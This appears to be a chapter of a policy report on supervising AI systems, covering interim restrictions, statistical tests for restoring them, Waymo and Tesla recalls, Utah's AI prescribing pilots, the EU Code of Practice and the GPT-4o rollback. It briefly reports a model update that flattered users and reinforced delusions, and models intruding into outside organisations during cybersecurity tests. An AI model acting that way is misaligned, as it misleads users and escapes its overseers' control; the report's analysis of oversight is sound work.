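Supervisors often have to act before they know whether a system is faulty. Suppose a flag suggests that the triage tool's miss rate has doubled from 2% to 4% at a hospital with about 192 urgent patients a week. If that is true, the tool is missing about four more urgent patients a week. The hospital can have a nurse recheck everyone in the non-urgent queue, or it can suspend the tool and sort patients by hand. Both measures take up nurses' time and so delay care for other urgent patients, whether or not the tool is faulty.

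| Measure | Extra misses prevented each week if the tool is faulty | Other urgent patients delayed each week |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 |
| Second look | 2 | 0.5 |
| Suspension | 4 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the miss rate has doubled, and assume for now that a miss and a delay harm a patient equally. The second look is better than doing nothing when 2p is greater than 0.5, that is, when p is above 25%. If the rate has doubled, suspension prevents two more misses than the second look, but it delays 1.5 more patients whether or not the rate has doubled. Suspension is therefore the best choice only when 2p is greater than 1.5, that is, when p is above 75%.

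Without the second look, the hospital should suspend the tool if p were above 50%, because 4p would then be greater than 2. A milder measure such as the second look lets the hospital act on weaker evidence and raises the evidence needed for suspension. A hospital that can only leave a tool on or switch it off will do too little in some cases and too much in others.

These probabilities can be linked to the statistical triggers described earlier. Suppose that, from experience, one tool in a hundred gets this much worse. If the hospital then collects results that are 100 times as likely at a miss rate of 4% as at 2%, the probability of a fault rises from 1% to about 50%. A flag at that threshold would justify the second look but not the suspension.

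The levels shift with the circumstances:

- **Severity.** If a missed patient suffers twice as much as a delayed one, the second look is worthwhile above 12.5% and suspension above 37.5%.
- **Cost of losing the service.** If nurses have kept in practice and suspension delays only one patient a week, suspension becomes the best choice as soon as p passes 25%.
- **Reversibility.** If the hospital can lift a measure next week, a mistake costs it one week of the tool's benefits. If the company stops maintaining the tool after a withdrawal, the hospital may lose those benefits for good.

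Withdrawal therefore requires more than evidence that the tool is faulty today, because the company may be able to repair it. The supervisor should also have to show that a repair or a narrower restriction is unlikely to work, or that the company has refused to make one.

The table sets out a standard for each measure and compares it with the evidence in the school bus case.

| Measure | What the supervisor should have to show | Evidence in the school bus case |
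|---|---|---|
| Review | A reason to suspect a problem | One media report about a fleet driving two million miles a week |
| Interim measure | A credible risk of serious harm before the review ends, and a measure likely to reduce it | Repeated violations near children, and a new fix with a short record |
| Lasting restriction | A finding that the system is unsafe or unlawful in the restricted use | Violations continued after the fix, but the query into their causes is still open |
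| Withdrawal | A finding of cause or breach, and no adequate repair or narrower limit | Nobody has shown that narrower limits would fail |

A supervisor can impose an interim measure without knowing the cause of the problem. If patients on one ward keep falling ill after using a machine, the hospital should stop using it there without waiting for engineers to find out what is wrong. But the supervisor does need a reason to think the measure will help. Restricting the triage tool to adults would not help if the missed patients were all adults.

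### Three restrictions on robotaxis

Waymo has had to set interim limits for several faults. One recall covered software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road, where it might lose control. Waymo had not yet developed a repair, so as an interim remedy it limited driving in bad weather and updated the cars' maps. NHTSA records that every affected vehicle had this update by 20 April 2026.

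Another recall concerned software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Again, no repair was ready, so Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to detect and avoid such zones, according to NHTSA.

Both limits meet the standard for an interim measure. The possible harm was serious, the limits covered the conditions in which the fault could appear, and Waymo could lift them after a repair. The disruption was also modest, because passengers could still use the service on other roads and in better weather. Waymo adopted both limits as part of its own recalls, so neither case shows whether NHTSA would have imposed them on an unwilling company.

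In the more contentious school bus case, Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. On 5 December 2025, the company announced a recall but declined to suspend service, saying it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo had a reasonable argument, since it had identified a cause and installed a repair, but the repair had been on the whole fleet for less than three weeks. A full suspension would have taken the service away from many people to prevent a danger that exists mainly when children are travelling to and from school. A narrower limit, such as keeping the cars off school bus routes at those times, would have reduced the same danger with much less disruption. Because this limit would have disrupted little and the possible harm was severe, even a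 modest probability that the repair was incomplete would have justified it.

The limit need not have lasted long. Waymo's 12 citations came over about seven weeks, or roughly 1.7 a week. If the repair had changed nothing and citations had kept arriving at random at that rate, the chance of two weeks without one would have been only about 3%. The cars would have had to keep driving the bus routes during those weeks, since otherwise an absence of citations would not be evidence about the repair, but Waymo could have put trained safety drivers in them.

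The later incidents support this judgement, but the case for a limit rested on what people knew in early December, when the repair was new and the violations had put children at risk. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If so, the argument for a school-hours limit is weaker now, even though NHTSA's formal investigation has reached a later stage.

The case also shows what happens when different parties hold the knowledge and the power. Gaube and colleagues say that effective intervention requires both knowing when to act and having enough control to do so. Austin's school district could see the violations through its bus cameras, but it could only issue $300 tickets and ask Waymo to stop. Waymo could have restricted its cars within hours, but it had a commercial reason not to. NHTSA had the strongest legal powers, but it had sent its detailed questions only two days before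 Waymo refused the district's request.

### Fairness to the company

An interim measure can restrict a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong. A public investigation can also drive away customers, and few of them may notice if the regulator later closes the case. The company should therefore know the allegation, see the evidence for it, and have a chance to respond to someone who did not make the original decision.

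In NHTSA's formal procedure, the manufacturer receives questions in writing and can submit its own analysis, and a panel of experts may review the evidence before NHTSA requests a recall. These steps are slow, but they reduce the chance that a safe product is removed from the market because one investigator made a mistake.

Most cases do not reach that stage, however. If the manufacturer files a recall during an investigation, NHTSA calls it an "influenced recall" and makes no formal finding. This saves time and gets repairs to drivers sooner. But a company may accept a recall it considers unjustified because a dispute would cost more, and the evidence then remains untested. A company can also describe the defect narrowly. Waymo's recall covered one software fault that the company had already repaired, and NHTSA had to open a new query to examine the incidents that followed.

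Poor records make the problem worse. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found missing documentation in 22 of 24 investigations from 2018 and 2019. It also found that 41% of the agency's records on potential defects lacked the score that should determine their priority. A manufacturer would find little documentation to compare if it wanted to argue that NHTSA had treated it more harshly than a competitor.

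Holding a full hearing before imposing an interim measure could defeat the measure's purpose. If the triage tool may be missing four extra patients a week, waiting two months for a hearing could mean more than 30 extra missed patients. The supervisor should instead give written reasons when it imposes the measure and let the company respond within days. Confidential business information may justify withholding some details from the public, but not from the company under investigation.

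### Reviews that come too late

The opposite objection is that a careful review may finish long after the harm has occurred. The Inspector General's audit found that 26 of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 missed NHTSA's own time targets.

| Investigation | Target at the time | Average time open, 2018–2019 sample | Current target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 617 days | 8 months |
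| Engineering analysis | 365 days | 1,001 days | 18 months |
| Recall query | 120 days | 488 days | 8 months |

Eleven of the 27 investigations were still open when the auditors did their analysis, so the final averages must have been higher. NHTSA's staff blamed limited resources, a surge in correspondence and the time manufacturers took to answer. They also mentioned the time managers spent wording petition rejections tactfully. The defects office grew from 54 to 88 employees between 2016 and 2021, but the number of new investigations each year hardly changed.

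The current targets are more realistic but much longer. NHTSA's first evaluation of Waymo and the school buses still missed its target, running for 385 days before the recall query replaced it. By then, the faulty August software had been out of use for almost a year. A review this slow can't protect anyone from a particular version of a system that changes every few weeks. It can still examine how the company tests its updates and trains its remote workers, practices that are likely to change more slowly.

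Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, has been under review for longer. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.4 million vehicles in October 2024 and moved to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million in March 2026. The agency is concerned that the cameras may not detect when glare or dust is blocking their view. If the engineering analysis takes the full 18 months, it will end almost three years after the case began.

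Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes under review, according to Newsday. Investigators could test that claim by replaying the crashes with the newer version. Even if Tesla is right, the update might not have prevented the other six, and drivers continue to use the software during the review.

A slow review makes interim measures more important, but it does not justify withdrawing a system on weaker evidence. In the triage example, a second look is worthwhile above a probability of 25% whether the review takes a week or a year, because the missed cases it prevents and the delays it causes grow at the same rate. But inaction does much more harm over a longer review. At a probability of 50%, a second look would on average prevent one missed case and delay 0.5 other patients over a week, compared with 52 missed cases and 26 delayed patients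 over a year.

A temporary limit that lasts a year can damage a company as much as a final decision would, even though no one has proved a fault. The supervisor should therefore have to produce more evidence each time it renews the limit, such as replay results or a larger sample of cases. If the supervisor has had the data and the time to find a fault but still has only its original suspicion, it should let the limit lapse. If the evidence is missing because the company has withheld it, the limit should stay until the company hands it over.

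## Evidence for loosening oversight or restoring a system

A hospital that has restricted a system has to decide when to lift the restriction, and a regulator that starts a new system under close supervision has to decide when to relax that supervision. In both cases, the company may point to a period without harm, which is often weak evidence of safety.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a system causes harm in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance that n cases pass without harm is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate of harm that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

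(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system handles n cases without causing harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate of harm is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 100 harmless cases, the true rate could still be about 3%, because a system that harms 3% of patients has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 of them without harming anyone. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 harmless cases.

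A single harmful event raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The rule also holds only if somebody notices every harm. If half of the harmed patients never report the harm, the bound for a record with no reports is 6/n.

### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments in Utah. Patients upload photos of their faces and answer health questions, and the AI recommends a treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside some state rules for a limited time to study a product in use. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and covers only the service Nolla described in its proposal.

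In Utah's pilot of AI prescribing for acne, physicians review the AI's recommendations for the first 100 patients before they reach a pharmacy. For roughly the next 500 patients, physicians review prescriptions after the AI has issued them, Nolla's chief medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Bruce (2026) instead reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that this stage ends at the 500th patient, after which a physician checks a weekly sample.

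| Patients without a harmful event | Highest plausible rate of harm | Chance of this record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost zero |

Even if the AI seriously harmed one patient in a thousand, it would probably reach the lightest stage of oversight with a clean record. Most of the reassurance therefore has to come from limits on what the AI may do. It can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it may not treat minors, patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, or people with severe acne. Doctors already know a great deal about the safety of these treatments, and 500 more patients add little.

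The first 100 patients provide even less evidence about harm than the table suggests. If a physician stops a dangerous prescription, the patient is safe and no harm is recorded. The record therefore reflects the AI and its reviewers working together, but in the next stage prescriptions go to the pharmacy without being reviewed first. The number of prescriptions the reviewers had to correct is more useful evidence.

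### What the stages test

The state's tests do look at those corrections. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes these stages for Nolla's type of pilot:

| Stage | Review by physicians | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two independent physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy | At least 95% agreement with the AI and no missed hard stops, across hundreds of cases |
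| 2 | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them | No separate figure given |
| 3 | Physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every reported adverse event or disagreement | None, as this is the last stage |

These rules differ from the news reports, which mention 100 patients for the first stage and a weekly sample for the last. The number of patients matters because finding no harm in 300 would give an upper bound of 1% on the rate of harm, rather than the 3% given by 100.

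The 95% agreement mark is useful but imprecise. If physicians agree with the AI on 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. Physicians may also agree because they make the same mistake as the AI, or because they see its answer before forming their own and defer to it. The rate also weights all disagreements equally, although choosing a slightly weaker cream matters much less than treating a patient who should have been refused.

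The rule on hard stops deals with that last problem. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must prevent the AI from prescribing. But far fewer patients test this rule than use the service. Suppose one applicant in 20 should trigger a hard stop. Among 100 applicants, about five would, and even if the AI stopped all five, its true miss rate could be as high as 45%. Among 300 applicants, about 15 would, and if the AI stopped all 15, its true miss rate could still be as high as 18%.

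The company can improve on this with test cases, because it can create as many pregnant test patients as it needs. Nolla told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. Such tests can show whether the AI follows its rules when it has the relevant information, but they show less about how it handles real patients who leave out a fact or don't yet know it.

A missed benchmark stops the advance to the next stage. The company must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians must then go back to reviewing every prescription. The published rules do not specify what would restore the lighter review. Counting patients without another event would be a poor method. After one severe event in 500 patients, the upper bound on the rate is 0.95%, and about 290 more patients without another event would bring it back to 0.6%.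 But if the AI had misread a type of photo, it would still misread that type after 290 patients with other types of photo.

Lighter oversight also slows the collection of evidence. If the AI issues 500 prescriptions a month and physicians audit 10% of them, they check 50. If 2% of all prescriptions were wrong, a month's audit would have a 36% chance of finding no errors.

### The earlier renewal pilot

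Utah's first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, began under an agreement signed in October 2025. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, and cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) set out three phases. Physicians would review renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterwards, and then check 5–10% of renewals each month.

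The agreement named benchmarks for each phase, such as the rate at which physicians agreed with the AI, but set no thresholds for passing. Several benchmarks had little to do with safety, including patient satisfaction and the share of prescriptions that reached the pharmacy's computer. Without thresholds, a company could not fail, and a regulator had no figure to cite when refusing to let the company advance.

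The patient count was also weak because the approved list contained about 190 drugs, so 250 patients spread evenly across it would provide fewer than two cases per drug. A clean record could come almost entirely from common, safe drugs. Under the state's revised rule, each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is much better, but a rare, risky drug could still advance because the other drugs in its group have a clean record.

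About three months after launch, Utah's Doctronic pilot was still in its first phase. The progress report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says there had been no reports of serious safety incidents. By Doctronic's own analysis, cases where the AI and the physicians disagreed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the AI. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had planned to measure most of them in later phases.

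In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* quotes the company's reply that physicians oversaw every prescription in the first phase. The state gave the same reason for refusing, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). This is a sound argument against suspending the first phase, because suspension would have prevented little harm if a physician was already checking each renewal. It does not support moving to the second phase, in which the AI sends renewals to pharmacists before a physician sees them.

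The board's concerns influenced the drug list. Members had questioned several drugs, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide and adding checks for other drugs. For example, patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. The state later removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list. Experts could identify the danger of flecainide from what they knew about the drug, but a clean record would probably not have revealed it in time.

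The memorandum also notes that the pilot's evidence is limited because people choose whether to use the service, and nobody knows how users differ from non-users. If early users are mostly healthy people who find computers easy, their results provide little evidence about frail patients with several illnesses.

Another difficulty is that the AI relies mainly on the patient's answers and pharmacy records of dispensed drugs. A full medical record might show that a patient's kidneys had begun to fail. If the reviewing physician also lacks that record, both may approve the renewal, and the case will count as agreement. The office proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records, but it did not want to exclude those who refused.

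The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated presentation to the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fairer comparison than a fixed 95%, because two careful doctors can reasonably differ. But disagreements that occur equally often can still differ in how much harm they cause, so the state still needs to examine each case. The initial term of the state's agreement ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the state has extended it.

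### How many cases would restore the triage tool

Harm to patients is rare, but a triage tool's errors are common enough to count directly. Suppose the hospital restricted the tool after its miss rate rose to 4%, and the company has since repaired it. The hospital wants to show that the rate is now below 3%.

If doctors check 850 urgent cases and find that the tool missed 17, the observed miss rate is 2% and the upper bound is about 3%. A tool with a true miss rate of 3% would have only about a 5% chance of missing 17 or fewer. At 100 cases a week, collecting this evidence takes eight and a half weeks.

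A sound tool could easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is exactly 2%, it has only a slightly better than even chance of making 17 or fewer misses in 850 cases. To give it about an 80% chance of passing, the hospital needs a limit of 36 misses in roughly 1,600 cases, which take 16 weeks to collect.

The hospital could instead reverse the bet it used to raise the flag. It starts with 1 unit of imaginary money, multiplies it by 0.98/0.96 after each correct result, and halves it after each miss. At a true rate of 4%, the average multiplier is

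0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × (0.98/0.96) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1

The bet is fair at a 4% miss rate and loses money on average at any higher rate. If the hospital lifts the restriction when the money reaches 20, a tool that still misses 4% of patients has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however often the hospital checks. A tool that has returned to a 2% miss rate passes after about 470 cases on average, or less than five weeks.

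Designing the same bet to exclude 3% rather than 4% raises the average to about 1,540 cases. The hospital should decide which rate it needs to exclude before it looks at the results, because otherwise the company can argue for whichever limit its tool meets.

### A known cause and a tested repair

Counting ordinary cases is a slow way to test a repair because few of them involve the fault. Suppose the tool missed half of the stroke patients whose notes mentioned only dizziness, and such patients make up 1% of urgent cases. Only eight or nine of them would appear in 850 urgent cases. Even if the repaired tool caught all nine, it could still be missing up to 28% of such patients.

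A test aimed at the fault can do much better. The hospital could search several years of records for 60 similar patients and run both versions of the tool on them:

- The old version should miss about 30. If it misses none, the records do not reproduce the fault, and the test cannot show that the repair worked.
- If the repaired version misses none, the rule of three puts its miss rate for these patients below about 5%.

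The company must not have used these 60 records to make the repair, or the tool may pass only because it has learned those particular cases. The hospital also has to check for side effects. The company could pass the test by sending every dizzy patient to the urgent queue, which would make other patients wait longer.

A successful repair can substantially reduce the number of ordinary cases the hospital must wait for. Suppose the hospital is 95% sure that the tool is faulty, with a miss rate of 4%, rather than sound, with a miss rate of 2%. To bring the probability of a fault below 25%, it needs results about 57 times as likely from a sound tool as from a faulty one. That takes about 640 cases on average if the tool is sound. If the test on old records has already reduced the probability to 50%, the results need to be only three times as likely, which takes about 170 cases.

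The ordinary cases are still necessary because the fault may have more than one cause. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the company had repaired the software fault it identified. The hospital should be even more cautious if misses fall without a repair or other known cause. The tool may confuse sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with flu, and misses may have fallen because the flu season ended. In that case, a low number of misses in summer would not show how well the tool will work the next winter.

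### Who checks, and on which patients

A company has an interest in showing that its repair worked, so someone else should choose the test cases, or at least check how the company chose them. Utah's program uses outside auditors, who receive records without patients' names and try to break the system's safeguards. The state also added outside validation of Doctronic's reported data, which helps because the companies employ the physicians whose names appear on the prescriptions.

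Hospital managers who want to avoid blame have the opposite incentive. They might keep rejecting a sound tool, even if patients wait longer without it, because nobody will criticize them for being careful. An outside reviewer could ask them what evidence is missing.

The test cases must also resemble the patients the tool will see once the restriction is lifted. Evidence from adults does not justify using the tool on children, and success at one hospital does not guarantee success at another. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, warns that different patients and data can degrade a medical AI system's performance, and that the decline may go unnoticed for months. A hospital could accept another hospital's evidence that a software repair works, but it should check the overall miss rate on its own patients.

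### Why the bar for lifting a restriction may differ

In the earlier example, a second look by a nurse was worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeded 25%. Changing the rules has its own drawbacks, so the hospital should not drop this measure as soon as the probability falls below 25%.

But changes do have drawbacks. If the probability moves between 23% and 27%, nurses could receive new instructions every few days and start to ignore them. The hospital can prevent this by requiring the second look when the probability rises above 25% and lifting the requirement only when it falls below, say, 15%. The model with three cutoffs has a similar gap, because adopting a product can require more confidence than keeping it in use.

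The reason for the restriction matters more. If the hospital imposed a temporary restriction because it suspected a fault, the restriction should normally lapse unless the hospital finds more evidence. If the hospital has found a fault, it has good reason to expect the fault to continue, so the company should have to show that its repair worked.

The harm that each kind of mistake could cause can also justify requiring more evidence to loosen oversight than to tighten it. In Utah's acne pilot, a single severe event restores full physician review, but a return to lighter review should depend on much more evidence, because lightening review too soon could injure patients, while restoring full review unnecessarily only takes up physicians' time. This reasoning is weaker for the triage tool, because keeping a sound tool switched off also delays urgent care.

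A very high bar also discourages repairs, because a company that expects its product to stay restricted whatever it does has little reason to pay for them. When the hospital imposes the restriction, it should therefore write down what the company has to show to get it lifted. The hospital can add requirements later if it discovers a new fault, but not simply because the company has met the old ones.

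### Gathering evidence during a restriction

A restriction can prevent the system from producing the evidence needed to lift the restriction. If the hospital switches off the triage tool completely, it will have no new cases from which to judge whether the tool has improved.

In shadow running, the tool sorts every patient but the nurses do not see its answers, so its mistakes cannot affect treatment. Doctors later compare those answers with what the patients turned out to need. In 850 cases of normal use, by contrast, a tool that still missed 4% of patients would miss about 17 more than one that missed 2%. Shadow running also avoids the problem of judging a prediction after someone has acted on it.

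It cannot show how nurses will respond to the tool. They may distrust it after the restriction and overrule it when it is right, or they may assume the repair has made it infallible. The hospital can find out only by letting some nurses use it.

The hospital could begin with adults on the day shift, when senior doctors are available, and have a nurse recheck the non-urgent queue. But narrow limits produce evidence slowly. If only a tenth of the usual cases qualify, the hospital will collect ten a week instead of 100, and 850 cases will take more than a year and a half. It can collect evidence faster by running the tool in shadow on everyone else. It can then measure the tool's accuracy on the shadow cases and learn from the limited use how well nurses work with it.

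Utah's first stage lies between these two methods. The AI's recommendations affect real patients, but only after physicians approve them. This protects patients better than a later review does and produces a record of corrections. To measure the AI's errors fairly, the physicians should record their own decisions before they see the AI's.

### When a flag should expire

A flag should expire only after enough favorable evidence, because a hospital could clear a flag with a fixed end date by waiting. Suppose that after a flag is raised, there is a 50% probability that the triage tool's miss rate has doubled. If the rate has not doubled, it takes about 460 further cases on average to reduce that probability to 5%. A hospital that checks 100 cases a week could close the flag after about five weeks, while one that checks 20 would need about 23 weeks.

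If the review deadline passes first, the senior reviewer who takes over can assign more doctors to check cases. Small hospitals could also combine their results, provided they use the same version of the tool and treat similar patients.

Reviewers should keep a closed flag on record. If the tool was flagged for missed strokes last winter and the same signal returns this winter, they should be more suspicious from the start. A flag should also carry over to a new version until someone has tested whether the fault is still there, because the company may have changed something unrelated.

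### Conditional authorisation

Conditional authorisation is permission to operate within limits that widen, narrow or lapse according to later evidence. Utah's pilots are an example. Unlike with ordinary approval, the company receives permission before it has all the evidence and must then collect the rest.

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* on 10 September 2026. Its recommendations begin with "proportionate lifecycle regulation", which means adjusting the rules to the risk and continuing to supervise a product after its launch. The next chapters cover responsibility across the health system, and trust and transparency. In the foreword, the commission's chairs want regulation to keep out products that are unsafe, ineffective or "not yet ready".

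Conditional authorisation could help with products in that last group. A hospital might use a promising triage tool, with a nurse reviewing its decisions, while the company collects the 850 cases that testing before release could not provide. Patients would get some of the benefit early, and the nurse's review would limit the harm if the tool proved worse than expected.

The main objection is that regulators may not enforce the conditions. According to Harvey, the UK, the EU and the US all shifted more of their supervision of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. Harvey thinks this could benefit patients and developers, "but only if the monitoring is properly enforced and funded". The concern is reasonable, because American drug companies have a poor record on promised follow-up studies. A company gains little from a study that might restrict a product it already sells.

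A regulator can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what happens if the evidence does not arrive. Suppose the triage tool's permission requires the company to deliver the 850 cases within six months. If the company misses the deadline, the tool could automatically return to shadow running. The regulator would not have to open an investigation or prove that the tool was dangerous, and the company would have a strong reason to deliver on time.

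Utah's agreements include part of this design. Permission lasts at most 12 months unless the state extends it, and the state can end an agreement at any time for any reason. But a regulator will hesitate to let a permission lapse once many hospitals depend on the system. The conditions should therefore require each hospital to keep its manual procedure, and more hospitals should be added only as the evidence grows.

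Regulators also need enough staff to read the evidence. In a presentation, the State of Utah asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. If the state approved them all, their monthly reports would total 480 a year, not counting any audits or investigations. A regulator with too few staff should admit fewer products or charge companies for supervising them.

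## General-purpose models

The hospital's triage tool does one job, so doctors can count its mistakes and compare them with the 2% the hospital accepted. The same general-purpose model may summarise a patient's notes, draft a contract and write software. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most standards for managing AI risks date from before such models existed. Those standards start from a system's intended purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and what it can do depends on how people phrase their requests and which other software they connect to it.

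### No single error rate

The triage tool's average could hide a decline among patients over 80, and this problem is far worse for a general model. Suppose a chatbot gives a bad answer in 2% of conversations, and the rate doubles only for medical emergencies, which make up one conversation in a thousand. The overall rate then rises to 2.002%. The developer could monitor emergencies separately, but people use these models for more purposes than anyone has listed.

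What counts as an error also varies. If a model invents a convincing symptom, that helps a novelist and endangers a patient.

### Harm in other companies' products

Many uses of a general-purpose model take place inside products that its developer did not build. Suppose 40 companies each have a product that uses the same model 10,000 times a month, and a fault in the model causes one serious mistake in every 100,000 uses. The fault causes about four serious mistakes a month across all 40 products, but each company can expect only one in about ten months and will probably treat it as a fluke or blame its own software.

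If the developer runs the model on its own servers, only the developer could examine all 400,000 monthly uses. However, like the triage tool's maker, it learns what happened to patients only if someone reports it. A hospital may know what happened to its patients, but it doesn't know what is happening in the other 39 products.

Developers can also lose track of their own data. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its models into outside organisations, which it had found by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found those records in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant,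 and found no other incident as severe. An outsider could not have done that search alone, but Anthropic found the fourth incident because it was preparing to give data to one.

Outsiders may not know whether a developer's safeguards are switched on. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The public learned of this from a document that Anthropic published in August 2026.

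### What the EU Code asks of developers after release

Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Developers that do not sign the code can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

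Before release, a developer that has signed the Code must write a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable and listing the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This is one of the Code's best features, because the developer has to write down its triggers before it has to worry about losing customers.

After release, the developer has to monitor the model. The Code's example methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, payments to people who find faults, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. The developer must monitor the model inside its own products but has no such duty for products that other companies build, although it must tell those companies how to report serious incidents. Serious incidents start the Code's separate reporting deadlines.

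| Event | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| The model reaches a point the developer has set, such as a certain amount of training or a wider group of users | Run a lighter evaluation, which can be automated |
| The developer has good reason to think its case for accepting the risks has materially weakened | Carry out a full risk assessment and update the report within a "reasonable" time |
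| The developer plans a change to the model that would materially weaken that case | Finish the assessment and the updated report before releasing the change |
| Six months pass, if the model is among the developer's most capable on the market | Repeat the assessment and send the AI Office an updated report |
| The risks are no longer acceptable, or soon will not be | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again |

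The case for accepting a model's risks can weaken after a near miss, the addition of a new tool, a new kind of use, or a discovery that the original tests were poor. It can also weaken after an incident involving a similar model, so a developer may have to reassess its own model because of a competitor's accident. The six-month rule has exceptions, for instance if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed or the developer will release a more capable model within a month.

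The main weakness is that the developer sets most of the levels itself. It must define measurable tiers for each major risk, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and allow a safety margin. A developer could still set the important tier so high that its models will not reach it for years. The AI Office can challenge this because it receives the reports almost entirely without redactions. Companies that build on the model get less information, since the Code entitles them at most to a published summary.

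### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release:

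| Evidence | Result | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good | Favoured release |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Favoured release |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI went ahead despite their doubts |
| A test for sycophancy | The release process did not include one | None |

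A larger trial would not have solved the problem. People often like flattery, so the model's sycophancy probably improved its results. That preference may also have helped cause the sycophancy. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

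OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It monitored the results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, as an interim measure, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours, so the whole release was reversed about five days after it began.

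OpenAI could act this fast because every conversation passed through its servers and it had kept the old version. Its account does not mention a preset level of complaints that would have forced a withdrawal. Amid loud complaints from outsiders, staff decided that the model was not meeting their expectations. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

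A rarer fault would have been much harder to notice. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in a million each week. That is 500 people a week among 500 million users, but a one-week trial with 100,000 users would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over a behaviour problem even if the only evidence is an expert's judgement. The Code, which came later, might not have stopped this update, because it requires a new assessment before a material change and OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle".

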